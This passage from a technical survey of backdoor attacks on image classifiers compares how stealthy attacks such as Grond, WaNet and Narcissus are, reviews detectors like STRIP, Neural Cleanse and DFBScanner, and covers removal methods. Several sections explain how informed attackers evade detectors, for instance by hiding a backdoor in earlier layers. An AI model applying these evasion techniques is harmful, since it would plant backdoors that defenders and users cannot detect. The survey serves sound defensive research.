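A high bound also doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues found that the largest bound in a BadNets network on CIFAR-100 was 4.64, compared with 4.92 in a clean one, even though the backdoor worked every time. When they retrained four attacks with new random seeds, the bound typically varied by 17 per cent, and the order of the attacks changed so much that the average rank correlation between seeds was −0.07. TAC varied about as much, but the order of the attacks by TAC was more stable. Zheng and colleagues compared channels within one network, so these results don't contradict theirs. The maximum is harder to compare across networks because ordinary training also changes it.

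To correct for the size of the trigger, Tajalli and colleagues combine the two measures in what they call the TAC-UCLC product (TUP). For channel $j$ of the last convolutional layer,

$$\text{TUP}_j = \frac{\text{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\text{TAC}_j^{\text{clean}}}\cdot\text{UCLC}_j.$$

The ratio compares the channel's reaction to the trigger with that of the same channel in a clean network trained on the same data. TUP is high only when the reaction is unusual and the bound is high. Correcting for the clean network's reaction can change which attack scores higher. On CIFAR-10, the maximum TAC was 6.23 for Narcissus and 3.90 for BadNets, but the average TUP was 2.15 for Narcissus and 16.2 for BadNets. Narcissus has the lower TUP because its trigger is large and would disturb a clean network as well.

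Averaging can hide a backdoor that depends on one channel. If one of 512 channels had a product of 1,000 and the others had 1, the average would be just under 3. The measure also misses anything in earlier layers, and the ratio gives too favourable a score to triggers that already affect a clean network strongly. Tajalli and colleagues describe the bound as an estimate of a channel's influence on later layers, but the formula covers only the path from the image to the channel, so TUP does not show whether the rest of the network uses that channel.

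### Ten attacks measured in three places

Tajalli and colleagues ran ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Imagenette and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They used ResNet-18 for the main comparison. Nine attacks ran at two poison rates on each dataset, and DFBA, which uses no poisoned data, ran once on each. For each of the 76 resulting configurations, they computed ten measures of the input, three of the features and three of the weights. A higher value on any measure means a larger footprint. They then calculated a rank correlation for each pair of measures, which is 1 if both put the configurations in the same order and −1 if one reverses the other.

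| Measures compared | Average within datasets | All configurations together | 95% interval for all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Features with features | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weights with weights | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with features | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with weights | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
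| Features with weights | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

The intervals are wide because configurations of the same attack share a trigger and so are not independent evidence. The researchers accounted for this by resampling whole attacks, which makes the effective sample closer to ten than to 76. The negative correlation between stealth in the input and stealth in the weights could therefore be zero. Excluding configurations with an ASR below 60 per cent strengthened the correlation to −0.32, but the interval still reached 0.05.

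The evidence is stronger that measures of the same place agree more than measures of different places. The gap between the two averages was 0.50, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62. Some measures of the same place agree by construction, since PSNR repeats the MSE, CDBI uses the same map as the silhouette score and TUP contains two other measures. Without these three, the gap fell to 0.35, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52. A low score in one place is therefore a poor guide to scores in the others. If there is a trade-off, it is between the input and the weights. The table shows no sign of a conflict between the features and the weights, since attacks with a small footprint in one tended to have a small footprint in the other, although part of this correlation comes from weak backdoors.

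To compare attacks, Tajalli and colleagues gave each configuration a percentile on each measure within its dataset and averaged the percentiles, so 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest. The table below omits DFBA, which had larger footprints in both the features and the weights than the nine attacks listed.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Input | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
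| BadNets | data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Patch | data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| WaNet | training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFST | training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Grond | training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

No attack has the smallest footprint in the input, the features and the weights at once, whether or not the failed attacks are counted. Among the five attacks that only poison data, none beats another in every column. One would expect this on a trade-off frontier, but with so few attacks it could easily happen by chance. Among the attacks where the attacker controls training, Grond beats DFST in every column but has a larger input footprint than WaNet and BppAttack.

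Tajalli and colleagues also compared these footprints with the results of ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, after adjusting for the dataset and the original attack success rate. Attacks with a small footprint in one place tended to evade the defences that examine that place, but no single measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

The researchers repeated part of the study on two other architectures, with mixed results. For the eight attacks trained on all three architectures, the ranking in the features on VGG16, another convolutional network, was similar to that on ResNet-18 (rank correlation 0.73). The ranking on a small vision transformer was much less similar (0.35), partly because several backdoors worked poorly there. The researchers had weight measurements for only three attacks on VGG16, and for none on the transformer because TAC and the Lipschitz bound apply to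 convolutional channels. The evidence for the apparent conflict between input and weights therefore comes almost entirely from ResNet-18.

### Why hiding in one place can cost another

The simplest explanation is that a faint trigger gives the network a weaker signal to learn from. Li and colleagues observed that early triggers contrasted sharply with the surrounding pixels, which helped the network learn them as features. An invisible trigger lacks this contrast, so the backdoor may be harder to activate.

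The Lipschitz constant makes the argument more exact. Suppose the trigger must change a channel's output by at least $c$ for the backdoor to work. By the definition of the constant,

$$\big\|F_k^{(l)}\big\|_{\text{Lip}} \geq \frac{c}{\|T(x)-x\|_2}.$$

The smaller the change to the image, the more sensitive a channel must be to produce the same effect. BppAttack has an $L_2$ distance of 0.525 on CIFAR-10, against 4.92 for Blend, so it would need at least 9.4 times as much amplification. But the inequality does not require the attacker to create this sensitivity. Clean networks are already overly sensitive to adversarial perturbations, so an attacker who builds the trigger from one may need to add very little to the network.

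Tajalli and colleagues' measurements partly fit this account. At a 5 per cent poison rate on CIFAR-10, BppAttack had a TUP of 21.0 and Blend had 3.68. Across all configurations, the strongest correlation between measures taken in different places was a negative one between TUP and the $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of all the changes to the colour values. Its interval ran from −0.80 to −0.47. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because TUP divides by the clean network's reaction, and a small trigger usually causes a small reaction, which makes the ratio larger. The result still shows that small triggers need more amplification than a clean network would give them, but not that a defender without the trigger could easily see this amplification.

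WaNet's trigger is faint in the input but has a strong effect inside the network. The attacker controls training and warps each poisoned image slightly along a fixed, smooth pattern. Nguyen and Tran found that with ordinary poisoning, the network learned small pixel-level side effects of the warp instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy for a standard detector to find. They therefore also trained the network on images with other, random warps and correct labels, so the finished network has to react to the fixed warp and ignore others like it.

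On CIFAR-10, WaNet changed images half as much as BadNets as measured by $L_2$, but its maximum TAC, which measures how strongly channels react to the trigger, was 10.7 against 3.90. WaNet's maximum TAC was also higher on the other three datasets at the same poison rate. Xu and colleagues had suggested that invisible triggers need more influential features to succeed, which can make them more noticeable in the features than visible triggers. The later figures support this less well, since WaNet had a lower silhouette score and DSWD than BadNets on CIFAR-10 and a smaller average effect on the features.

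Adap-Patch, as Xu and colleagues describe it, gives some triggered training images their correct labels, varies the trigger during training and uses a stronger version at test time. The correct labels weaken the link between trigger and target class, which makes the attack harder to detect but less effective. The stronger test trigger makes up for some of that loss, but it consists of patches that a person could notice.

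The success of Adap-Patch varied enormously in Tajalli and colleagues' tests:

| Poison rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |
| 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Only two of these eight configurations exceeded 60 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the lower poison rate worked far better, with even the weakest of 15 runs reaching 71.5 per cent. But Xu and colleagues obtained an ASR of 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 at five poison rates from 0.3 to 5 per cent. The attack evidently depends a lot on its settings, so the low figures may partly reflect how hard it is to reproduce, and not only how much effectiveness it loses by hiding in the features.

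Adap-Patch also hides its training images better than its test images. Its silhouette scores in those 15 runs were between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 networks with other backdoors was 0.37. Its DSWD values, which are computed from test images with the full trigger, overlapped with those of the other attacks.

### Grond, an attack designed to be quiet everywhere

Xu and colleagues designed Grond to avoid these conflicts. Like Narcissus, it adds a universal perturbation to correctly labelled images of the target class, but the perturbation is fainter. In both attacks, the trigger works with features the network would learn anyway. After each pass through the training data, the Grond attacker finds the channels with an unusually high Lipschitz bound and replaces their weights with the layer's average, which forces training to spread the backdoor over more channels. Xu and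 colleagues expected a backdoor that leaves little trace in the input and the weights to leave little in the features too, and they list Grond as the only attack in their comparison that is stealthy in all three.

Their evidence is strongest for the weights. In ten other backdoored networks, they switched off the channels with the highest TAC and could always find a threshold that disabled the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. With Grond, switching off these channels also reduced clean accuracy, which suggests that the backdoor shares channels the network uses to classify clean images. For the features, they relied partly on t-SNE maps, where Grond's poisoned images mixed better with the target class when training included the step that replaces weights. These maps are weaker evidence than a measurement because t-SNE distorts distances.

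Tajalli and colleagues confirm the result for the weights, where Grond had the smallest average footprint. In 15 runs on CIFAR-10, its TUP was between 1.68 and 1.87, against at least 3.61 for the 28 comparison networks. A smaller trigger usually means a higher TUP, but Grond is an exception. Its $L_1$ distance was well below Blend's (87.6 against 230), yet its TUP was about half as high. This fits the idea that a trigger based on existing sensitivities needs little extra amplification, although the ratio in TUP would favour such a trigger anyway.

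A defender will compare a suspect network with honest ones, so the smallest Lipschitz bound is not always the most stealthy, although Tajalli and colleagues treat zero as the ideal. On CIFAR-10, their clean network had a maximum bound of 6.09, while Grond's was between 3.44 and 4.60 over the 15 runs. Grond's was also below the clean value on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, but not on Tiny-ImageNet. A network without any of the usual sensitive channels might therefore look suspicious. To find out, one would need the range of values among many honestly trained networks, including those whose trainers deliberately keep weights small.

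In the features, Grond was stealthier than most attacks, with an average footprint of 0.33, but less stealthy than Adap-Patch, at 0.23. At a 5 per cent poison rate on CIFAR-10, its silhouette score of 0.435 was slightly higher than WaNet's, and its DSWD was almost the same. In the input, its average footprint of 0.42 was slightly larger than that of the BadNets patch. This is partly because several measures give better scores to triggers that leave most pixels unchanged, even if the few changed pixels are conspicuous, so it does not mean that people would notice Grond more easily. But on Tiny-ImageNet, Grond's trigger also had a larger $L_2$ distance than the patch, at 6.31 against 4.99, and a lower PSNR.

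Stealth also reduced Grond's attack success rate (ASR). Xu and colleagues reported an ASR of 98.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a 5 per cent poison rate and 94.1 per cent on a 200-class part of ImageNet. In the later study, Grond reached 92.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 but only 58.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 60.2 per cent on Imagenette, at the higher of the two poison rates in each case. Only one of its eight configurations passed 80 per cent. Xu and Picek worked on both studies, so the later one is not independent, though its figures are less favourable to their attack.

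Grond is therefore the best compromise among these ten attacks, with no footprint above the middle of the range. Its trigger is fairly faint and its footprints in the weights are small, which is evidence against a strict trade-off between the two. But it does not achieve the claimed stealth in all three of the input, the features and the weights, and it requires the attacker to control the training.

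### Reporting a claim of stealth

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that anyone who calls an attack stealthy should say where it is stealthy and report its footprint together with the attacker's access, the poison rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). A general claim of stealth needs at least one measure each for the input, the features and the weights. For the input, they suggest a pixel-level measure and a perceptual one. For the features, they suggest a measure of overall separation, plus CDBI if the poisoned images may split by class. For the weights, they ask for both the reaction to the trigger and the Lipschitz bound or a similar measure, if the tester has white-box access.

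They advise against combining the measures into one score. When they excluded attacks with an ASR below 80 per cent, the separate rankings for the input, features and weights each kept a rank correlation of at least 0.76 with the originals, but the correlation for the combined ranking fell to 0.56. An attacker could also design a backdoor to do well on any fixed set of measures, as Grond already does with the Lipschitz bound.

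These measures suit a researcher who planted the backdoor and wants to study it. Of the 16, only the Lipschitz bound can be computed from the weights alone. The rest require clean images and either the trigger or the poisoned training data, and TUP also requires a clean network trained on the same data. A defender usually has none of these except perhaps some clean images, so a large footprint in the study may still be hard to find in practice.

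## Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender without the trigger can still look for a backdoor, and researchers use the word "detection" for at least five different tasks:

| Task | What the defender examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag poisoned training examples | The training set and a network trained on it | A list of suspect examples |
| Flag triggered inputs in use | Each input as it arrives | Accept or reject the input |
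| Judge a whole model | The finished network | Backdoored or clean |
| Recover one working trigger | The finished network | A pattern that activates the backdoor |
| Recover the trigger rule | The finished network | A description of every input that activates the backdoor |

A defence can succeed at one task and fail at another. A filter that recognises triggered inputs can't show in advance that a network is clean, because the attacker may not have sent any such inputs yet. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) try to recover the trigger by searching for the smallest pattern that produces the backdoor's effect, but they point out that this pattern may be smaller than the real trigger or look different.

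The rule that determines which inputs activate a backdoor is harder to recover than a single trigger. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes triggers that are already part of the scene, such as a car of a rare colour. A defender who found one photograph that activated this backdoor would not know whether the colour, the type of car or the background mattered. If the backdoor uses a different trigger for each image, a recovered trigger may work on only one image.

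The classic detectors for training examples, inputs and whole models date from 2018 and 2019. Each relies on an assumption that later attacks broke.

### Spectral Signatures: poisoned examples as outliers

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* describes a way to find poisoned training examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes the features $R(x_i)$ of all the examples with a given label. Let $\bar R$ be their average and $v$ the direction in which they vary most. Each example gets the score

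$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender does this for every label, removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. The method assumes that the network has learned to rely on the trigger, so the trigger shifts the features of all the poisoned examples in the same direction. If the shift is large enough, the features vary most along that direction. The signal was too weak in tests on the raw images.

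They prove that the method works if the two groups' averages are far enough apart. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned and neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. It is then sufficient that

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|_2^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

For certain detection, the averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart at 5 per cent poisoning and about $24\sigma$ apart at 1 per cent. An attacker who poisons fewer examples is therefore harder to catch with certainty, although the method may still work at smaller distances.

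On CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. In 14 of the 16 attacks in their main results, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after the removal step. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network classified only 2.0 per cent of plane images with the trigger as "bird", down from 74.2 per cent before removal. The rate for a clean network was 1.2 per cent.

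The removal step also discards many clean images. In each class, it removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. If the defender expects at most 250, it removes 3,750 images across the ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. It would remove just as many from an unpoisoned dataset, so it ranks examples but doesn't establish whether the data has been poisoned. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, also objected that the researchers had not tested whether harmless outliers would cause errors.

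Clean-label attacks can violate the assumption. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on classes that each contained 100 poisoned images. The method flagged 135 images per class, but in most tests none of them were poisoned, even though the testers had specified which class to examine. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones. The poisoned images were apparently closer to the middle of the class than the clean ones.

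But correct labels do not always defeat the method. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reimplemented it and measured how many triggered images the network classified correctly before and after retraining. The figure rose from 41.9 to 85.6 per cent for a clean-label attack on 5 per cent of the training set, but only from 19.9 to 31.0 per cent for a dirty-label attack on 1.5 per cent. The poisoned images in the 2018 tests all came from one class, while those in this dirty-label attack probably came from many, which could spread their features over several directions.

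Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that a wide range of existing attacks separated poisoned from clean features. They then designed Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend to prevent this separation, and detectors that relied on it performed poorly. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method for removing backdoors, still uses the score, but without the square, and flags examples far above the average. The sign of $v$ is arbitrary, so without the square the poisoned examples could just as easily be far below the average.

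### STRIP: predictions that survive blending

STRIP checks inputs while the network is in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming image with $N$ randomly chosen clean images and calculate the average entropy of the network's predictions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i},$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. If the image carries a trigger, the trigger usually survives the blending and the network remains confident in the target class, so $H$ is low. The defender measures $H$ on clean images and sets a threshold that, for example, only 1 per cent of them fall below.

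The formula for $H$ measures how unsure the network is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues explain the method by saying that predictions vary for a clean image and stay fixed for a triggered one. If the network confidently classified four blends of a handwritten digit as 5, 3, 0 and 7, $H$ would be close to zero even though every prediction was different. The method works because blending a clean image usually makes the network unsure. This effect is weaker for handwritten digits, where clean images averaged about 0.2 bits of entropy, compared with about 1 bit on CIFAR-10. Digits were also the only dataset in the main tests on which STRIP missed any triggered images, at most 1.85 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it missed none of 2,000 triggered images while rejecting 1 per cent of clean ones.

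Checking an image with ten blends, which was enough for traffic signs, added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6.

STRIP relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the picture. When Gao and colleagues made a trigger 90 per cent transparent, STRIP still missed only 0.1 per cent of triggered images, and the ASR fell slightly. A backdoor that works only on certain source classes is harder for STRIP to detect. Gao and colleagues trained one that succeeded on 98.2 per cent of images from seven source classes but on only 19.7 per cent of ships and 12.4 per cent of trucks. Its triggered images still had a different spread of entropies from clean ones, but a defender without triggered examples could not tell where to put the threshold.

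An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train against it. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a backdoor trained so that clean and triggered images have similar entropies, which leaves no useful threshold for separating them. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images. This test is too small to show much, because a detector that catches one triggered image in eight would miss all 20 about 7 per cent of the time.

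### Neural Cleanse: a suspiciously small pattern

Neural Cleanse judges a whole network and needs only some correctly labelled images. For each class, Wang and colleagues search for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that turn an image $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search looks for the smallest mask with which the network assigns images from all the other classes to the class being tested. For the target class, the smallest pattern can't be larger than the attacker's trigger, which already does this. A clean class should need a much larger one.

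The defender then looks for an outlier among the sizes. If most classes need patterns of about 64 pixels, with a typical deviation of 13, then a class that needs only 16 is 3.7 typical deviations below the others. The defender concludes that the network has a backdoor targeting that class, and the pattern found for it is a candidate trigger.

This requires a small trigger that works on every class, and most classes must be free of backdoors so that the target stands out. A large trigger breaks the first condition. Gao and colleagues cite reports that a cartoon cat blended over the whole image evades Neural Cleanse, but in their own test STRIP separated every triggered image from the clean ones. They also infer from published results that Neural Cleanse stops working when more than 36.9 per cent of classes are targets. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that methods of this type work against reusable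 patches but work poorly when the trigger depends on the image or the attacker has tampered with the parameters.

Clean networks can cause false alarms. *EX-RAY* (2021) points out that a small pattern made of a class's own strong features can act as a trigger even in a network that was never attacked. One such pattern resembled the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, and made the network predict "junco".

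### Error rates and rare backdoors

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored items that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags:

$$\text{TPR}=\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{backdoored}],\qquad \text{FPR}=\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{clean}].$$

A detector's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) mean little unless the tester says whether they are measured over training examples, inputs or models. The distinguishing advantage is $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, which is 0 for a detector that raises alarms at random and 1 for a perfect one. Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable show that this advantage is close to zero for every test that runs in a reasonable time.

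Most detectors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true and false positive rates. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that a defender needs. However, a modest AUC can be good enough. In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, a detector had an AUC of only 0.744, yet removing the highest-scoring tenth of the training set raised accuracy on triggered images from 49.6 to 84.1 per cent.

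Neither rate is the probability that an alarm is correct, which also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 models have backdoors and that a detector has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent. It flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or 15 per cent, are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of models with backdoors,

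$$\Pr[\text{backdoored}\mid\text{alarm}]=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

A second detector with the same rates and independent errors would raise this to 77 per cent for models that both flag. But the errors may well be correlated, because both detectors could flag a clean network that has a strong natural trigger.

### A scanner from 2026 and attackers who know it

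Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examine only the network's final layer, which turns features into class scores. A trigger must raise the target class's score above all the others, so training tends to leave unusual weights or an unusual bias (a constant added to the score) for that class. Their scanner, DFBScanner, calculates up to 62 statistics from these numbers and compares the results with those from clean networks. A scan takes about a millisecond and needs no images, but the initial set-up requires reference models. The researchers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones.

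They compared it with older detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. The last column below applies the formula above to their rates, assuming that 1 per cent of models have backdoors.

| Detector and test | TPR | FPR | Advantage | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58.3% | 13.8% | 0.45 | 4% |
| BARBIE, from 2025 | 87.9% | 59.1% | 0.29 | 1.5% |
| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 1.0% | 0.96 | 51% |
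| DFBScanner, larger test | 97.2% | 4.2% | 0.93 | 19% |
| DFBScanner, informed attacker, CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 6.1% | 0.06 | 2% |

The Neural Cleanse TPR comes from adding up the results for each dataset, which give 700 of 1,200 models, or 58.3 per cent. The paper reports a total of 45.3 per cent, which does not match. BARBIE flagged more than half of the clean networks. Yu, Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because their clean networks, trained from different random starting points, varied more than BARBIE's decision rule could handle.

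The abstract gives the false positive rate as 0.95 per cent, or 2 of the 210 clean networks. On the full set of 382 clean networks, DFBScanner flagged 16, or 4.2 per cent. At this higher rate, the share of alarms that are correct falls from about half to a fifth. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, and the models used to set up the scanner included the same types of attack as the test. But when they set it up with a random half of the attacks, its true positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.2 to 88.2 per cent, so it does not depend heavily on having seen each attack.

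The detector depends on the attacker not knowing how it works. Yu, Fang and colleagues tested two informed attackers. One penalised unusual weights in the final layer during training, which lowered the TPR to 65.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 56.7 per cent on GTSRB. The other kept the final layer of a clean network fixed and trained the backdoor into the earlier layers, which lowered the TPR to 11.7 and 2.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced ASR by 2.7 points and clean accuracy by 1.4 points, while the fixed layer reduced them by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The attack that evaded detection better therefore lost more ASR and clean accuracy, as a trade-off would predict, though two designs are not enough to show that no attack could evade detection as well with smaller losses.

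A test against attackers who do not know the detector gives only an upper estimate of its protection. Evading a particular detector is also weak evidence of stealth. The attacker with the fixed final layer evaded DFBScanner by moving the backdoor to a part of the network the scanner does not check, and Yu, Fang and colleagues suggest searching the earlier layers for it. An attack may also evade a detector because the detector is bad. In their comparison, about four in ten backdoored networks evaded Neural Cleanse, most of them without any special effort. A small footprint is better evidence of stealth, though not proof, because it gives the size of a difference and does not depend on a particular detector's threshold.

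### Can a trigger be told from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that it is impossible to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger unless you make assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with the right label, so it can't be identified as poisoned by looking at it. They also found a trigger in the original dataset, where adding a tennis ball to an image could make the network predict "tennis ball". A detector that flags every pattern that can control the network's predictions will therefore flag natural features as well.

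Every detector must assume something about the backdoor or the data. Some assume that poisoned features can be separated from clean ones, and others that the trigger is small. Others assume that learning the poisoned examples does not help the network on clean ones, which a clean-label attack can violate. Still others assume that the clean data contain enough examples of every feature the network needs, which is unrealistic because many useful features are rare.

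They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be a network's average output on examples with some feature when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is $g(k+1)-g(k)$, the effect of adding one more example. If a backdoor based on $p$ poisoned examples works, $g(0)$ is small and $g(p)$ is large, so the strength must be high for some $k$ between 0 and $p$. To estimate feature strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. Removing the examples that their method flagged raised accuracy on triggered images to between 83 and 85 per cent in all eight experiments and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

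However, this argument does not show that the strength is high at the $k$ where it is measured. In one experiment with 5 per cent poisoning, half of the poisoned examples were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more had no effect. The AUC for the estimated strength was only 0.609. Training on 30 per cent of the data instead of half raised it to 0.993, but a defender would not know in advance which share to use.

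One could argue that the tennis ball is not a backdoor, because nobody planted it. Wang and colleagues require a backdoor to be trained into the model, so by their definition the difference lies in the network's history. That definition does not help a defender who can see only the data. Khaddaj and colleagues would answer that if a natural feature controls the network better than the planted one, a defence has no reason to prefer the planted one. This is reasonable if the aim is a network that nobody can manipulate, but less convincing if the aim is to find out whether a supplier tampered with the network.

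Another reply is to supply the missing assumption. EX-RAY, which predates the argument by two years, tries to separate backdoor triggers from natural ones by comparing their features. It treats a pattern made of the target class's own features as natural. An attacker could exploit this by building the trigger from those features, much as Narcissus does. DFBScanner compares a network with clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues say a detector must have this kind of outside information, so DFBScanner's success does not refute them. Their argument rests on examples rather than a theorem, and it leaves open how much a modest amount of trusted data would help.

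## What counts as removing a backdoor

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the network, but may not have enough clean data to train a new one. The alternative is to repair the existing network, which Abbasi and colleagues describe as removing or mitigating the backdoor while keeping the model useful. This description covers anything from a trigger that works less often to a network that behaves as if nobody had tampered with it.

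### Three standards of removal

The weakest standard is that the ASR falls to about the level of a clean network. However, ASR counts only the errors that land in the target class, so it misses any other harm the trigger still does. A stricter standard is that the network again gives triggered inputs their true labels. For images from outside the target class,

$$\underbrace{\Pr[f(T(x))=y]}_{\text{correct}}+\underbrace{\Pr[f(T(x))=t]}_{\text{ASR}}+\underbrace{\Pr[f(T(x))\notin\{y,t\}]}_{\text{other errors}}=1.$$

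Suppose a repair lowers the ASR from 100 to 2 per cent, but the network gives only 60 per cent of triggered images their true label. The remaining 38 per cent get other wrong labels. An attacker who wanted stop signs to pass as speed-limit signs has mostly failed, but the network still misclassifies two in five stop signs that carry the trigger sticker. The trigger may also cover part of the image and confuse a clean network, so the repaired network should be compared with a clean one on the same triggered images. If the clean network labels 92 per cent of them correctly, the repair has left a gap of 32 points.

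A combined score can hide this gap. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, rate repairs by their defence efficacy rate (DER):

$$\text{DER}=\frac{(\text{fall in ASR})-(\text{fall in clean accuracy})+1}{2},$$

where a rise in either counts as zero. (Their printed formula is slightly different, but this version reproduces their results.) If the repair in the example left clean accuracy unchanged, it would score 99 per cent. Doing nothing would score 50 per cent.

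The strictest standard requires that the backdoor not return easily with further training. Users often retrain a network for a new task, and the new data might contain a few poisoned examples. A relearning test imitates this by briefly training both the cleaned network and one that never had a backdoor on data that include a few triggered examples with the target label. If the cleaned network learns the backdoor much faster, its weights probably still held part of it.

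Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, define complete unlearning as a match with a clean network on both kinds of input:

$$f_{\text{cleaned}}(x)=f_{\text{clean}}(x),\qquad f_{\text{cleaned}}(T(x))=f_{\text{clean}}(T(x)).$$

This definition is an exact version of the second standard. The theory treats the network as approximately linear in its weights. Under that approximation, the definition would also guarantee the third standard, because two networks with the same outputs would respond to further training in the same way. Real networks follow the approximation only roughly, so two of them could give the same outputs on every test image and still relearn a backdoor at different speeds.

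### Retraining on clean images

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training on correctly labelled images without triggers. The network may lose its response to the trigger as its weights adjust, but because these images don't contain the trigger, the loss never penalises the backdoor directly.

Some methods therefore try to move the weights further. FT-SAM minimises the loss at the worst point in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. Feature shift tuning (FST) pushes the final layer's weights away from their backdoored values, which forces the features to change as well. I-BAU and SAU use adversarial unlearning, which searches for small changes to clean images that fool the network, then trains the network to label the altered images correctly. This works against a backdoor if some of these changes have a similar effect to the trigger.

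### Pruning

Pruning assumes that the backdoor depends on a few neurons or channels, which the defender can switch off. With the trigger, the defender could choose the channels that react to it most strongly. Without it, they need some other sign:

- Fine-Pruning measures how active each neuron is on clean images and removes the least active ones, on the assumption that the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary images leave idle. It then fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy.
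- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for sensitive neurons. It makes small changes to the neurons' weights that do as much damage as possible on clean images, learns which neurons to turn down to limit the damage, and removes those it has turned down most.
- Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues, removes channels whose Lipschitz bound is unusually high for their layer. It needs no images, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests it took about two seconds.

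### Recovering the trigger and training it away

A defender who can recover a trigger, for example with Neural Cleanse, can add it to clean images and train the network to give them their true labels. If $\hat T$ adds the recovered trigger and $\ell$ is the loss on one image, the new weights minimise the average of

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(\hat T(x)),y\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the triggered copies count. Ordinary fine-tuning is the case $\lambda=0$. If $\hat T$ is the attacker's real trigger, the loss penalises the backdoor itself. Defenders can rarely do this, but researchers use it as a benchmark for other repairs.

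BTI-DBF, a more recent recovery method, first identifies which features the network needs for clean images. It then trains a generator to produce triggers that change the remaining features. It can therefore recover triggers that vary from image to image, but it has trouble when the backdoor and the clean classes share features.

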